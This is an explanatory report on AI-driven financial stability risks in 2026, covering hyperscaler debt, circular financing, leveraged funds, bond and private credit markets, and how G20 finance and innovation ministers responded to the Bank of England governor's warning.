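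*How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) rebuilt the $3 trillion figure from the seven companies' filings and found that most of it was their own leases and orders. Guarantees for other companies made up only about 4%, so it would be wrong to call the total hidden debt. The Fed also counts a dollar due in 15 years the same as a dollar due tomorrow. A data centre lease that costs $10 billion a year for 15 years counts as $150 billion, although the company gets the use of the data centre in return and, at 5% interest, would need only about $104 billion today to cover the rent.

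These are good reasons not to be alarmed by the total, but leases and orders can still hurt a company. If sales disappoint, a company can stop building data centres that it funds from profits, but it has to keep paying for any it has leased for 15 years. The Bank of England warns that these commitments "could come under strain" if investors expect less revenue from AI.

The largest hyperscalers could probably bear this for years, but smaller companies with weaker credit are more exposed. The Bank reports that lower-rated AI borrowers now pay a larger premium over safe interest rates (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026). The Fed found that the premium for highly rated companies in the wider American market had barely changed.

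If the AI boom ends badly, the Fed expects losses to fall on mutual funds, pension funds, insurers, private lenders and banks. The banks' exposure is nearly $1 trillion (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure*, 2026). This includes exposure to the largest technology firms and electricity companies, many of which could repay their loans even in a bad year. The Fed also reports that American banks' capital is near its highest level on record. Direct losses at banks therefore seem less likely than losses at funds and private lenders.

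AI borrowing can affect people who own no AI shares. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, said in September that hyperscalers' competition for capital was helping to push up US government bond yields, Roytburg reports. The Bank of England also thinks AI investment may be raising interest rates around the world. War and government deficits pushed yields up over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise is due to AI. Higher yields also raise the return investors require from shares, so heavy AI borrowing could lower the price of AI shares.

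### How cross-investment spreads trouble

On 18 November 2025 Microsoft, Nvidia and the AI developer Anthropic announced a deal of the kind that worries Bailey:

1. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion.
2. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.
3. Microsoft provides that computing on Nvidia's chips, which it has to buy.

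Microsoft therefore invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing and buys chips from Nvidia. If Anthropic sold much less than it expected and could not pay for all the computing it had ordered, Microsoft would have data centres with too few customers, and its stake in Anthropic would be worth less. Microsoft would probably order fewer chips, and Nvidia would then lose sales as well as part of its investment.

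Nvidia's shareholders could lose far more from lost orders than from the investment itself. Losing the entire $10 billion would cost Nvidia about two weeks' profit at the rate it was earning in late 2026. If Microsoft cut its orders by $20 billion a year, Nvidia might lose about $11 billion in annual profit. At 25 times profit, that would reduce its market value by about $280 billion.

Deals like this can be sensible. Carmakers, for example, have lent money to their customers for decades. Anthropic's $30 billion commitment is also twice what Microsoft and Nvidia promised to invest, so at least half of the money has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

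But such deals make it hard to know how much demand there really is. For example, a chip maker might invest $10 billion in a start-up that spends all of it on the chip maker's products. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the chip maker reports a $7 billion profit and also owns part of the start-up, even though no outside customer has paid anything yet. If the start-up then fails, the chip maker writes off its $10 billion stake and has lost $3 billion overall. The ECB makes this criticism, writing that "circular financing is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

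Chip makers also support their customers with guarantees. The Fed reports that they often guarantee lenders a minimum value for the chips backing a loan. Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $105 billion at the Ohio campus of SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, according to Cape Fear Advisors. This guarantee pays out if a tenant becomes insolvent or fails to pay. It takes effect gradually as leases begin and declines over 20 years, so Nvidia may never owe close to the full amount.

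The timing of any payment is more worrying than the amount. AI companies are most likely to stop paying their rent in a slump, when Nvidia would also be selling fewer chips and its stakes in other AI companies would be losing value. The $105 billion is less than five months of Nvidia's profits at their 2026 level, but profits could be much lower by the time the guarantee was needed.

### Is it a bubble?

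In a bubble, prices rise far above what future profits can justify, and people buy mainly because they expect to sell for more. Nobody can prove that a bubble exists while it lasts, because future profits are unknown.

The best argument for high AI share prices is that the companies are making money. Nvidia made a profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter it reported on 17 November, on revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). By contrast, many internet companies had no profits in 2000, when the forward price-earnings ratio of the S&P 500 reached about 24. AI models are also improving very fast, as the British government's cyber tests show, and models that can do more work are worth more to their users.

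Sceptics can reply that Nvidia's revenue is other companies' spending. About 93% of it comes from data centres, and only a few companies build data centres on this scale. In the quarter that ended in July 2025, two direct customers accounted for 39% of Nvidia's revenue, although some direct customers are manufacturers that build the chips into servers for others. If a few companies stopped building for a year, Nvidia's sales could collapse. Its results are therefore much better evidence that hyperscalers are spending money on AI than that the spending will be profitable.

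Accounting rules add to the difficulty, because a chip maker records its revenue at once while the buyer spreads the cost over several years. If a hyperscaler buys $100 billion of Nvidia's chips and expects to use them for five years, it records a cost of $20 billion a year. At its latest profit margin, Nvidia records about $56 billion of profit immediately. Even if nobody pays to use the chips, the two companies' combined profits rise by $36 billion in the first year, though over the five years they would lose $44 billion. Both companies are in the S&P 500, so during a building boom the index can look more profitable, and therefore cheaper relative to earnings, than it will once the building slows.

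The returns that would justify the spending are also very large. If $5 trillion of data centres and chips last eight years on average and investors want a 10% annual return, the equipment has to earn

*$5 trillion × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10⁻⁸) ≈ $940 billion a year*

after running costs. That is about three and a half times Nvidia's profit at its latest quarterly rate. Longer-lived buildings would lower the figure and chips that soon become obsolete would raise it.

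Better models may not bring in that money, because competition can pass most of the benefit to customers. In AISI's tests, for example, the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro did some tasks far more cheaply than Anthropic's older Opus 4.5. Lower prices hurt companies that need high prices to repay their debts. The Fed compares the data-centre boom with the telecoms boom of the 1990s, and thinks the pace of investment may soon be higher than it was then. Much of the fibre-optic cable from that period later proved useful, but many of the companies that laid it went bankrupt first. Hyperscalers are much richer than those companies were, so mass bankruptcies are less likely this time, but a good return isn't guaranteed.

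Much depends on whether the profit forecasts are right. Analysts expect S&P 500 earnings per share to grow 16.5%, from $367.07 in 2026 to $427.70 in 2027, according to FactSet figures in MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026). Over the past 25 years, analysts' forecasts at the start of a year have been 5.9% too high on average. An error of that size would reduce growth to about 10%, which would be disappointing but not disastrous. It would also make little difference to the comparison with past price-earnings ratios, because those used optimistic forecasts too. The danger is an unusually large error, which a sudden cut in AI spending could cause.

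"Stretched" describes this market better than "bubble", since prices have largely followed profits. But now that the price-earnings ratio has fallen, the case for calling shares stretched depends mostly on how little extra return they offer over bonds and how much of the expected profit comes from the AI boom.

### AI shares after the letter

Shares did not crash after Bailey's warning. On 21 October the S&P 500 was still up 13.3% for the year. By 5 November the gain had shrunk to about 7%, according to 24/7 Wall St. AI shares, led by Nvidia, then swung sharply. In the week of 16 November the companies in the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology firms, lost more than $4 trillion in market value, although prices had partly recovered by 26 November, Dow Jones reports. In the same week Nvidia announced that its revenue had doubled, so strong current profits did not protect the sector.

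The Bank of England attributes some of the volatility to uncertainty about how fast companies can build data centres and how much they will earn from them. Some hedge funds made the swings larger by reducing their borrowing, but the effect on other markets was limited. The November falls were therefore a mild version of what Bailey feared, because they did not spread across markets enough to threaten financial stability. Even after the falls, the Bank thought shares looked expensive on some measures, according to 信報財經新聞's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026), a report from Hong Kong.

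Financial professionals also became more concerned. In the survey for the Fed's November report, 87% of respondents named AI as a major risk to the financial system, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). Their worries included cyberattacks, complex financing and weak AI profits dragging down the whole stock market.

Disappointing AI would hurt Nvidia and the hyperscalers, but very good AI could hurt older software companies, including some that have borrowed heavily from private credit funds. By early December Adobe, which sells design software, had lost 38% of its market value since the start of the year because investors feared that AI tools would replace its products, MarketWatch reports.

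## How borrowing could turn a market fall into a disorderly one

If AI shares lose 20% of their value, people who bought them with their own money are poorer but can wait for a recovery. Investors who borrowed may have to sell immediately, because their lenders want more collateral or because their fund's rules require it. Their sales push the price down further, which can force other borrowers to sell.

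Wealth Professional notes that borrowing in the stock market was a newer concern for Bailey in August than high prices or government debt. Such borrowing is more dangerous when prices are high, because they have further to fall, and when a few companies dominate the market, because many borrowers own the same shares and would all try to sell them at once if prices fell sharply.

### Leveraged ETFs

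A 2x leveraged ETF has to start each day with investments worth twice its investors' money. Suppose such a fund has $100 billion of assets and therefore $200 billion of exposure to shares. If shares fall by 5%, the exposure shrinks to $190 billion and the fund loses $10 billion, which leaves $90 billion of assets. Twice $90 billion is $180 billion, so the fund must sell $10 billion of shares before the next day. In general, a fund that promises *L* times the daily return must trade this amount at the close:

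*L × (L − 1) × assets × the day's return*

A fund that keeps its leverage constant has to sell when its holdings fall and buy when they rise. After a 5% fall, a 3x fund with $100 billion would have to sell $30 billion, while a 2x fund of the same size would have to sell $10 billion.

Funds that bet against shares add to this effect. For a fund that promises the opposite of the day's return, *L* is −1, so *L* × (*L* − 1) is 2, the same as for a 2x fund. When shares fall, this fund makes money and has to enlarge its bet by selling more. Many of these funds hold contracts with banks instead of shares, but the banks trade the shares to protect themselves, so the effect on the market is much the same.

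In its July report, the Bank of England put American leveraged share ETFs at about $200 billion, compared with about $15 trillion for ordinary ones. If the whole $200 billion were in 2x funds, a 5% fall would force them to sell $20 billion. If it were all in 3x funds, they would have to sell $60 billion. Holders of ordinary ETFs would sell $20 billion if they cashed in 0.13% of their investments. But leveraged funds would all have to sell near the end of the same day, and other traders can anticipate this and sell first. Recent growth in leveraged funds has also been strongest among those that hold AI-related shares, and $20 billion of sales would move the prices of those shares more than if the sales were spread across the whole market.

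In *Friday Facts*, Glow (2026) responded to Bailey's letter by questioning whether demand for leveraged ETFs was growing. These funds held $230 billion in assets worldwide, about 1% of all ETF assets. They took in a net $15.3 billion in the first seven months of 2026, less than 1% of the money that went into ETFs. Glow still thought the warning was justified in general, because heavy selling of these funds could move markets.

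The Bank had reported a significant increase in the funds' assets, but both accounts can be right. Glow's own figures show the funds' share of ETF assets rising from 0.94% at the end of March to 1.32% in June, the lowest and highest points in three years. Since little new money came in, rising share prices probably explain most of the increase. Growth from price gains is still a concern, because the size of a forced sale depends on the fund's assets, whether they came from new investors or past gains.

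New money from investors can reduce the selling. If they put $5 billion into the $100 billion 2x fund on the day of the 5% fall, it would have $95 billion of assets and $190 billion of exposure, and would not need to sell anything. Ivanov and Lenkey's Federal Reserve working paper *Are Concerns About Leveraged ETFs Overblown?* (2014) found that such flows substantially reduced these funds' need to trade on days of large price moves. This helps only while investors keep buying after falls. Private individuals own most of these funds, and in a long slump many of them might withdraw their money, which would add to the sales.

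### Hedge funds and momentum strategies

A hedge fund that buys $100 of assets with $25 of its own money and $75 of borrowed money holds assets worth four times its own money. If the assets fall 5% to $95, the fund still owes $75 and has $20 of its own left. To get back to four times its own money, it can hold only $80 of assets, so it must sell $15. The ETF formula also gives $15 (4 × 3 × $25 × 5%).

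Unlike the ETF, the hedge fund doesn't have to sell by the close. It can find more money or run with higher leverage for a while, if its lender agrees. The lender is usually a *prime broker*, the part of a bank that lends to hedge funds and holds their investments as security. If prices keep falling, the broker can demand cash, and if the fund can't pay, the broker can sell the investments.

The damage depends on how easily the funds find buyers. Suppose a group of such funds has $100 billion of assets and sells $15 billion after a 5% fall. In a calm market, this might lower prices by another 1%. The funds then lose $0.8 billion on their remaining $80 billion and have to sell $2.4 billion more, and the selling soon fades. If buyers have stepped back and the first sale lowers prices by 6%, the funds lose $4.8 billion and have to sell another $14.4 billion, almost as much as in the first round,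 and the correction becomes disorderly.

A hedge fund can also borrow more when share prices rise. After a 5% rise, the fund in the example can borrow another $15 to buy more shares. The Bank of England reports that hedge funds' balances with prime brokers worldwide rose by about 40% in a year to a record. Some of that increase probably reflects higher share prices. The funds had also concentrated their investments in certain industries, such as semiconductors. The main index of American semiconductor shares rose by 97% in the first half of 2026.

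In November the Federal Reserve found that hedge fund leverage was at its highest since the Fed's data began in 2013, and that a few funds accounted for much of it. Supervisors can watch a few funds more closely than hundreds, but the failure of one can hurt several banks at once. When Archegos, a private American investment firm, collapsed in March 2021, banks that had financed its large bets on a few shares lost more than $10 billion, though the wider stock market barely reacted.

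Momentum strategies can add to a fall even without borrowing, because they sell when prices have dropped. A simple one might own a share only while its price is above its average for the past 20 days. If the share has risen by a dollar a day to $120, that average is $110.50. A fall of about 8%, to $110, would make the strategy sell its whole holding. A 2x ETF would sell only about a twelfth of its exposure after the same fall. Many momentum investors use similar rules on the same popular shares, so they may sell within the same few days.

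Nobody publishes a reliable total for momentum strategies, partly because pension funds, hedge funds and private individuals can all follow them, so the best evidence is indirect. The Bank compares conditions in 2026 with those before the sell-off of summer 2024, when it thinks similar trading made price swings substantially larger. Japan's main share index fell by 12% on 5 August 2024 and rose by 10% the next day, which suggests that much of the fall came from forced selling rather than bad news about Japanese companies.

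### Government bonds

When shares fall, investors usually buy government bonds, which they consider safe. Bond prices then rise, which reduces the losses of anyone who owns both. This protection is less dependable because of the three weaknesses listed in Bailey's letter: heavy issuance, shorter maturities and leveraged buyers.

The United States adds $1 trillion to its debt every three to five months, according to Richter, and sells $500 billion to $600 billion of short-term bills in a typical week. Most of that money repays older bills, so a rise in interest rates soon increases the government's interest costs. If $6 trillion of its debt falls due within a year and rates rise by one percentage point, those costs soon go up by $60 billion a year.

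The buyers have also changed. The Bank of England cites an IMF estimate that investment funds, foreign investors and households now hold at least half of the government debt of the United States, Japan, the euro area and Britain. These investors are more likely than central banks or pension funds to sell when prices fall.

Hedge funds often buy government bonds as part of the *basis trade*. A fund buys a bond and sells a futures contract, a promise to deliver such a bond later at a fixed price. It earns the small difference between the two prices. The trade is worthwhile only on a huge scale, so the fund might put in $2 of its own for every $98 it borrows. It borrows through *repo*, a loan secured on the bond, often for a week or less. If lenders demand $4 of the fund's own money per $100 of bonds instead of $2, the fund can keep only half its bonds unless it finds more cash. It may have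 to sell the rest even though no government has missed a payment.

Hedge funds had about £100 billion of bets on British government bonds (*gilts*) made with borrowed money, according to The Standard's *Bank of England sees greater financial risks from AI and lending*. In December 2025, the Bank of England warned that forced sales could set off "a feedback loop of further forced selling", according to City AM's *Bank of England sounds alarm on leveraged hedge fund bond bets*. City AM also reported that officials were considering limits on the size of these bets.

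In *Financial Stability Report Press Conference* (2026), Bailey said that hedge funds' net repo borrowing against gilts fell by about 40% between the Bank's December report and mid-April, mostly in the five weeks after the war began. Their sales added to the rise in yields, but the market kept working. The Bank of England reported in November that hedge fund selling had also helped to push up French yields in the autumn, but with little effect on gilts or other markets.

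In August the US Treasury stepped in to hold down long-term bond yields after they reached their highest levels in decades, according to a Reuters report cited by Wealth Professional. A treasury can do this by buying back long-term bonds or by selling fewer of them and more short-term bills. Richter describes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as doing both to shift debt into bills. This makes long-term borrowing cheaper for companies and homebuyers, but it also means the government's debt comes due sooner, which is one of the weaknesses Bailey warned about.

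The Bank of England says markets expect growth from AI to help governments manage their debts. If investors lost faith in that growth, they might sell AI shares and the bonds of heavily indebted governments at the same time. Owning both would then no longer give investors the usual protection.

### Private credit

Private credit funds had lent an estimated $2 trillion by late 2025, according to City AM's *Growing threats to UK financial stability*. In his April letter, Bailey (2026) announced an FSB report on vulnerabilities in this market, and the FSB published it in May. At a meeting in London on 1 June, FSB members noted that the market had grown quickly and that parts of it had never been through a long downturn (FSB, 2026).

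City AM also reports that British banks had £173 billion of exposure to private market funds and the companies those funds back. A bank that lends to a private credit fund normally gets its money back before the fund's investors do, so the fund would have to lose a lot before the bank lost anything. But a worried bank can refuse to renew the loan, and the fund then has less to lend to companies.

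Withdrawals have already been a problem. Suppose a fund has $10 billion of loans and cash, lets investors take out 5% a quarter, and receives requests for 15%. It pays out $500 million and delays the other $1 billion. This limit stops the fund from having to sell its loans cheaply. But an investor who needs the money now may sell shares or bonds instead, spreading the trouble to another market. 樊 reports that American funds of this kind were still limiting withdrawals in November.

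Most private credit funds face no such rush. The Bank of England collected data on about 180 of them and found that just under a quarter of their investment in Britain, by value, was in funds that let investors withdraw at regular intervals, usually every three months. Around half of the private credit and private equity funds in its survey seemed to borrow little or nothing against their investments. Losses would therefore probably emerge over months or years. That is easier for markets to handle than a sudden sale, though it could leave companies short of credit for longer.

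Little public information is available about these loans, so it's hard to know how large the losses might be. In 2025 two American borrowers, the car parts maker First Brands and the car dealer and lender Tricolor, failed unexpectedly, and Bailey said their failures might be a warning of bigger problems, according to The Standard. AI investment made up 34% of private credit financing that year, up from 9% a year earlier, according to an OECD estimate cited by the Bank. The Bank is now asking fund managers how they would act in a severe downturn, but it doesn't expect to publish its final report until the first half of 2027.

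### From a cloud outage to a bond sell-off

In his letter, Bailey comes closest to connecting cyberattacks with markets when he mentions a combination of shocks. When FSB members raised the same concern in June, they also warned about outages at "critical nodes in the financial system".

Shocks can combine by coincidence or because one makes another more likely. Suppose a severe cyber incident has a 5% chance of happening in a given year and a severe market fall has a 10% chance. If they are unrelated, both will happen in the same year about once every 200 years. If the chance of a market fall is instead 30% in years with a cyber incident, both will happen about once every 67 years. One reason to expect a connection, according to the Bank of England, is that international conflict both raises the risk of cyberattacks and disrupts markets.

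The following scenario starts with an attack on a large cloud supplier and ends in the bond and credit markets. Each step has some precedent but also requires an assumption.

| Step | What has happened before | What the scenario assumes |
|---|---|---|
| An attack stops a cloud company's services for days | Amazon's accidental outage in 2025 took about 15 hours to fix | An attacker causes a much longer outage |
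| Investors sell AI shares | AI shares fell sharply in November 2026 on doubts about future profits | Investors see the attack as a threat to the whole industry |
| Leveraged ETFs and hedge funds sell more shares | The ETFs' daily trading rule requires it, and hedge funds have often cut their borrowing in a fall | Other investors don't buy at slightly lower prices |
| Hedge funds sell government bonds to raise cash | They sold gilts in spring 2026 and French bonds in the autumn | Losses on shares are large enough to force bond sales |
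| Bond markets seize up | This happened in the United States in March 2020 and in Britain in September 2022 | Central banks act too late |
| Private credit funds limit withdrawals | Some funds did so in 2026 | Investors sell other assets to get cash |

The least supported step is the one from the outage to a fall in AI shares. Amazon's share price rose on the day of its outage in October 2025. CrowdStrike's shares fell by 11% in a day after its faulty update in July 2024, but the S&P 500 fell by less than 1%. Investors treated neither as a problem for the wider market. Although no past case tests this, an attack could be different if it destroyed customers' data or if an AI model had carried it out, since investors might then expect governments to restrict such models.

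An outage could also force sales without changing anyone's opinion of AI. Suppose a hedge fund has to send its broker $200 million by noon because the shares it holds have fallen. The fund has the cash, but an outage has stopped its bank from making payments. The broker may wait, or it may sell the fund's shares to protect itself. The ransomware attack on ICBC's New York unit led to a similar shortage of cash. If many funds were in this position during a market fall, brokers would find it much harder to tell which ones had really run out of money.

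The evidence that losses on shares could spread to bonds is better but still incomplete. Some hedge funds own both, and the Bank studies how much they would have to lose on shares before they sold gilts. But the bond sales of 2026 began with the war and doubts about French public finances. They show that hedge funds sell bonds quickly under pressure, but not that losses on AI shares would make them do so.

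Bond markets have stopped working normally twice in recent years. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors rushed to sell US government bonds for cash while hedge funds unwound basis trades. The Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of the bonds within weeks. In September 2022, the prices of UK government bonds (gilts) fell so fast that funds used by British pension schemes had to sell gilts to meet demands for cash, which lowered prices further. The Bank of England stopped this cycle by buying £19.3 billion of gilts.

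### How large could the losses be?

The most detailed official estimate is in the Bank of England's July report. Its staff imagined a scenario in which investors decide AI will be less productive and profitable than they had hoped. In that scenario, American shares fall by 45% over six quarters, the dollar weakens, and companies pay an extra 3.5 percentage points of interest on top of safe rates. British output ends up 2.2 percentage points lower.

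AI companies make up about half of the S&P 500's value. If no other shares fell, AI shares would have to lose about 90% to bring the index down by 45%. The Bank has therefore described a slump that starts with AI and spreads to the whole American stock market.

More expensive credit accounts for about half of the damage to British output, or 1.1 percentage points, and falling share prices account for about 36%, or 0.8 points. A company refinancing £100 million of debt in this scenario would pay £3.5 million more a year, even if it had nothing to do with AI.

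The Bank concluded that British banks could survive this, because they had passed earlier tests against harsher conditions. It also thought a fall in share prices alone would be unlikely to threaten Britain's financial stability directly. But in its scenario American and British government bond markets keep working well, which makes the scenario much milder than the chain of events Bailey fears. The Bank says the consequences could have been more serious if those markets had come under pressure.

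Gita Gopinath, a Harvard economist and former deputy head of the IMF, estimated in *The Economist* in October 2025 that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust would cost American households more than $20 trillion and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. These figures measure shareholders' lost wealth, which might lead them to spend less. They don't measure losses to banks, and most of the money lost would not be borrowed. The estimate assumes that AI shares would do as badly as internet shares did after 2000, but it is not a forecast that they will.

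Neither estimate includes a cyberattack. The Bank's July report describes three scenarios for attacks that use frontier AI, but treats them separately from the share crash. In the worst one, companies can't fix software flaws as fast as AI finds them, and attackers hit several firms or suppliers at once, disrupting payments and trading. The Bank gives no figure for the losses. It is adding AI to its tests of how the financial system would handle cyberattacks, so better estimates may follow.

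### The case that markets would absorb a crash

Between 2000 and 2002 the S&P 500 lost almost half its value, yet the United States had only a mild recession and no banking crisis. Shareholders bore most of the losses, and few of them had borrowed enough to bring down a bank. Many AI shareholders today have not borrowed that much either, and American banks have plenty of capital to absorb losses.

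Forced sales also attract buyers. When British pension funds had to sell gilts in 2022, some hedge funds bought them, according to research cited by the Bank of England. The hedge funds had not suffered the same losses and could take advantage of low prices. Such buyers offer less protection if everyone has borrowed from the same banks. In an earlier Bank exercise, many hedge funds said they would have to close positions if banks reduced their repo lending, so a general shortage of loans could force these buyers to sell as well.

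American stock exchanges also pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, pause again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. A pause gives investors time to find cash and check the news. But it doesn't remove the need to sell, and a leveraged ETF that can't trade that day will have more to sell the next day.

Central banks provide the strongest protection, as they did in 2020 and 2022. High inflation can limit their freedom, because buying bonds and cutting interest rates can both push prices up, but it is more likely to deter them from cutting rates to support share prices than from buying bonds briefly. In 2022, when British inflation was about 10%, the Bank of England still bought gilts for a short time and later sold them. Governments are also more constrained than in 2020, since many now have larger debts and pay more to borrow.

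The autumn of 2026 partially tested Bailey's warning about a combination of shocks. Energy prices rose, government bond yields reached their highest levels in almost 20 years in several countries, and AI shares swung sharply, but little stress spread between markets. This is evidence of resilience, though no large cyberattack added to the strain. The Bank of England still concluded that the risk of several vulnerabilities being triggered at once had grown.

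## How the G20 finance ministers responded

Bailey's letter reached finance ministers and central bank governors shortly before their two-day meeting in Asheville, which was on other subjects. At the end of the meeting, all the ministers and governors present except China's agreed to a 17-paragraph statement. Five paragraphs mention AI, mostly as a source of economic growth, and none mentions frontier models.

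### The meeting in Asheville

The hosts, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Fed chair Kevin Warsh, tried to keep to uncontroversial subjects such as growth and government debt, according to Kirton's *Promising Progress from the G20 Finance Ministerial Meeting at Asheville* (2026), an analysis for the University of Toronto's G20 Research Group. Bessent also wanted support for deregulation and for sanctions on more banks to isolate Iran. The hosts invited American banking and pharmaceutical executives to take part.

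The guest list caused a dispute. Russia's finance minister, Anton Siluanov, attended for the first time since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and European officials refused to be photographed with him. The United States did not invite South Africa, which had held the G20 presidency the year before, but it did invite Poland, which is not a member. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, said Siluanov's presence had caused "a lot of discomfort around the table" (Hussein and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent says 19 finance ministers agreed 'cheap exports' are unsustainable*, Associated Press). Germany's finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, blamed the Iran war and American tariffs for holding back the world economy.

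While the finance ministers met, investors were selling government bonds around the world. On the second day of the meeting, the yield on Japan's 10-year bonds reached 3% for the first time since 1996, according to AsiaOne's *G20 finance chiefs except China back action on distorted trade* (2026), a Reuters report. Bailey had warned about fragile bond markets days earlier. Bessent told reporters he didn't think "we're in any kind of dire situation" on bonds.

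### Why there was no joint communiqué

A joint statement needs unanimous support in principle, Jiji Press' *G20 Finance Heads Urge End to Imbalance-Fueling Nonmarket Policies* (2026) explains. China would not accept four paragraphs, so the United States issued a chair's statement instead. This is a text that the host publishes in its own name, and a footnote records that every member present agreed to it except China. The US Treasury's web page restarts the numbering under each heading, but counted straight through, the paragraphs China rejected are:

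- **Paragraph 4,** on supply chains for energy, food, fertiliser and critical minerals, and on safe passage through the Strait of Hormuz.
- **Paragraph 10,** on trade imbalances, which calls on countries to end "non-market policies" that make them worse.
- **Paragraph 11,** which asks the IMF to examine those imbalances more closely.
- **Paragraph 13,** on restructuring the debts of countries that cannot repay them.

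China had its own reasons for each objection. It dominates the processing of critical minerals and has restricted exports of some. Its trade surplus reached a record $1.2 trillion in 2025, and many of the governments in debt trouble owe it money. Kirton, drawing on the *Financial Times*, adds that China objected to the wording on "predictable" navigation because of the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. None of the four paragraphs mentions AI, so every member present, including China, supported the AI passages.

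The lack of a communiqué was not unusual either. *China's objections derail G20 finance statement* (Brown, 2026) reports that several G20 finance meetings since 2022 have ended without one. The ministers agreed on a joint text in Durban in July 2025, but South Africa had to issue a chair's summary in October 2025 (Bretton Woods Project, 2025), and the United States did the same in April 2026.

### The five passages on AI

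In paragraph 5, ministers welcome investment in AI, computing and digital infrastructure because it could raise productivity. They add that governments should deal with the risks, including "potential financial sector" risks, and that AI can help to strengthen cyber resilience. That half-sentence on cyber resilience is the closest they come to Bailey's cyber warning. Bailey also thinks AI can help defenders, but he wrote mainly about attackers, whom the ministers don't mention. They don't specify the financial sector risks, which could include cyberattacks or, for example, a bank's AI model turning down good borrowers.

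In paragraph 6, on interest rates, central banks say they will try to tell whether AI is raising what the economy can produce or only adding to demand. A data centre immediately adds to demand for builders, chips and electricity, but raises what the economy can produce only later, if at all. A central bank that counts on the later gain too early may keep interest rates too low, let inflation rise and then have to raise rates sharply. That would hurt AI shares in particular, because so much of their value depends on distant profits.

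*Finance* (Kanth, 2026), a report for the developing-country advocacy group Third World Network, quotes an unnamed analyst who calls this passage naive because AI affects supply and demand at the same time. The analyst is right that this makes the task difficult, but central bankers promise only to try, and they have to make some guess whenever they set rates.

In paragraph 7, ministers call AI a "general-purpose technology" and say that countries which embrace its "responsible development, adoption, and diffusion" will probably set the pace of growth. The statement refers to how companies build models only in the phrase "responsible development", which contains no request or requirement.

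Paragraph 15, on financial regulation, starts with a commitment to modernise regulation, one of the American priorities. Ministers also support the FSB's work, promise to address "potential financial sector vulnerabilities" and look forward to the final version of the FSB's guidance for firms that use AI.

Paragraph 17 covers money laundering. Ministers say they are encouraged that the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards for fighting it, is paying more attention to fraud, including "exploitation of AI by fraudsters". They are more definite about harm here than elsewhere in the passages on AI. But using AI to imitate a customer's daughter on the phone is a different problem from breaking into a bank's payment system, and the two need different defences.

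### The letter and the statement compared

| Bailey's letter | Chair's statement |
|---|---|
| The war has raised energy costs | Concern about disrupted energy trade (paragraph 4, which China rejected) |
| Government bond markets are fragile | General promises of sound public finances (5), but nothing on bond markets |
| Private credit has hidden weaknesses | Nothing |
| AI valuations are stretched | Nothing; ministers welcome AI investment (5) |
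| Investors' leverage could deepen a fall | Nothing |
| Cross-investment ties AI companies and hyperscalers together | Nothing |
| Markets could suffer a disorderly correction | A possible "disorderly adjustment" linked to trade imbalances (10, which China rejected) |
| Frontier AI may make cyberattacks faster, wider and cheaper | Unspecified financial risks from AI, and AI as an aid to cyber resilience (5) |
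| Firms and critical third parties should prepare for several failures at once | Nothing |
| Governments should support safe model release worldwide | Nothing; "responsible development" of AI is good for growth (7) |

The "disorderly adjustment" in the ministers' statement would be caused by trade and savings imbalances, whereas Bailey's "disorderly correction" involves AI shares and leveraged funds. A country with a large trade surplus invests much of the money abroad, for example in American bonds. If investors in surplus countries suddenly stopped buying, the dollar and American bond prices could fall sharply. The ministers do mention a "financial channel" for such trouble, so the end result could resemble what Bailey fears. Their statement uses the word "leverage" only as a verb, in the passage about using AI for cyber resilience.

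The G20 Research Group counts the commitments in such texts. Kirton reports 41 from Asheville, six of them ambitious. Eighteen are about macroeconomic policy and six about financial regulation. He counts one on AI and another related to it, and concludes that finance ministers largely left the subject to the innovation ministers. That fits the text, where most mentions of AI are opinions or forecasts rather than commitments.

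The CADE Project's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards* (2026) gives a more favourable account. Its summary is accurate, but most of the safeguards it lists are against money laundering, fraud and problems with digital assets. The statement contains little on AI itself beyond the half-sentence in paragraph 5. Kanth criticises the AI passages for leaving out job losses and the damage that data centres can do. Neither account discusses the gap between the statement and Bailey's letter.

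### What Bessent said about AI

At his closing press conference, Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi would discuss AI policy when they met later in September. He wanted more guardrails to prevent "non-state actors" from building their own models.

This partly overlaps with Bailey's concern, since criminals are non-state actors. But criminals don't need to build a model to attack a bank. The attackers Britain's NCSC described in November used models that others had built. Guardrails on building models would do little about these groups unless they also covered what developers release and who can access it.

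Bessent was harsher about the industry's public relations, saying AI companies had done a "horrendous job" of explaining themselves to Americans and would have to convince people that the benefits would not all go to a small group. This is a political problem for the companies, largely separate from whether their models can find flaws in a bank's software or whether their shares are overpriced.

### The innovation ministers in Chapel Hill

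The G20's innovation ministers met on 1 and 2 September in Chapel Hill, also in North Carolina. Their work is closer to AI policy than that of finance ministers, so their meeting was a more natural place to take up Bailey's request about releasing models. They also reached consensus, which the finance ministers had not, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026).

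The ministers' joint statement from Chapel Hill (G20 (2026)) mostly takes the opposite approach. They call on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while leaving room for international discussions, and write that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs" through competition. The statement also covers AI in public services, training for workers, copyright, technical standards and supply chains. The ministers repeatedly call for "secure and trustworthy" AI, but they don't mention cyberattacks or explain how anyone should check a model before its release.

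The G20 issued *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) with the statement, asking governments to rely on the regulators each industry already has and to write new rules only where existing law leaves a gap. Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* describes the result as a call to refrain from rules that would hinder innovation.

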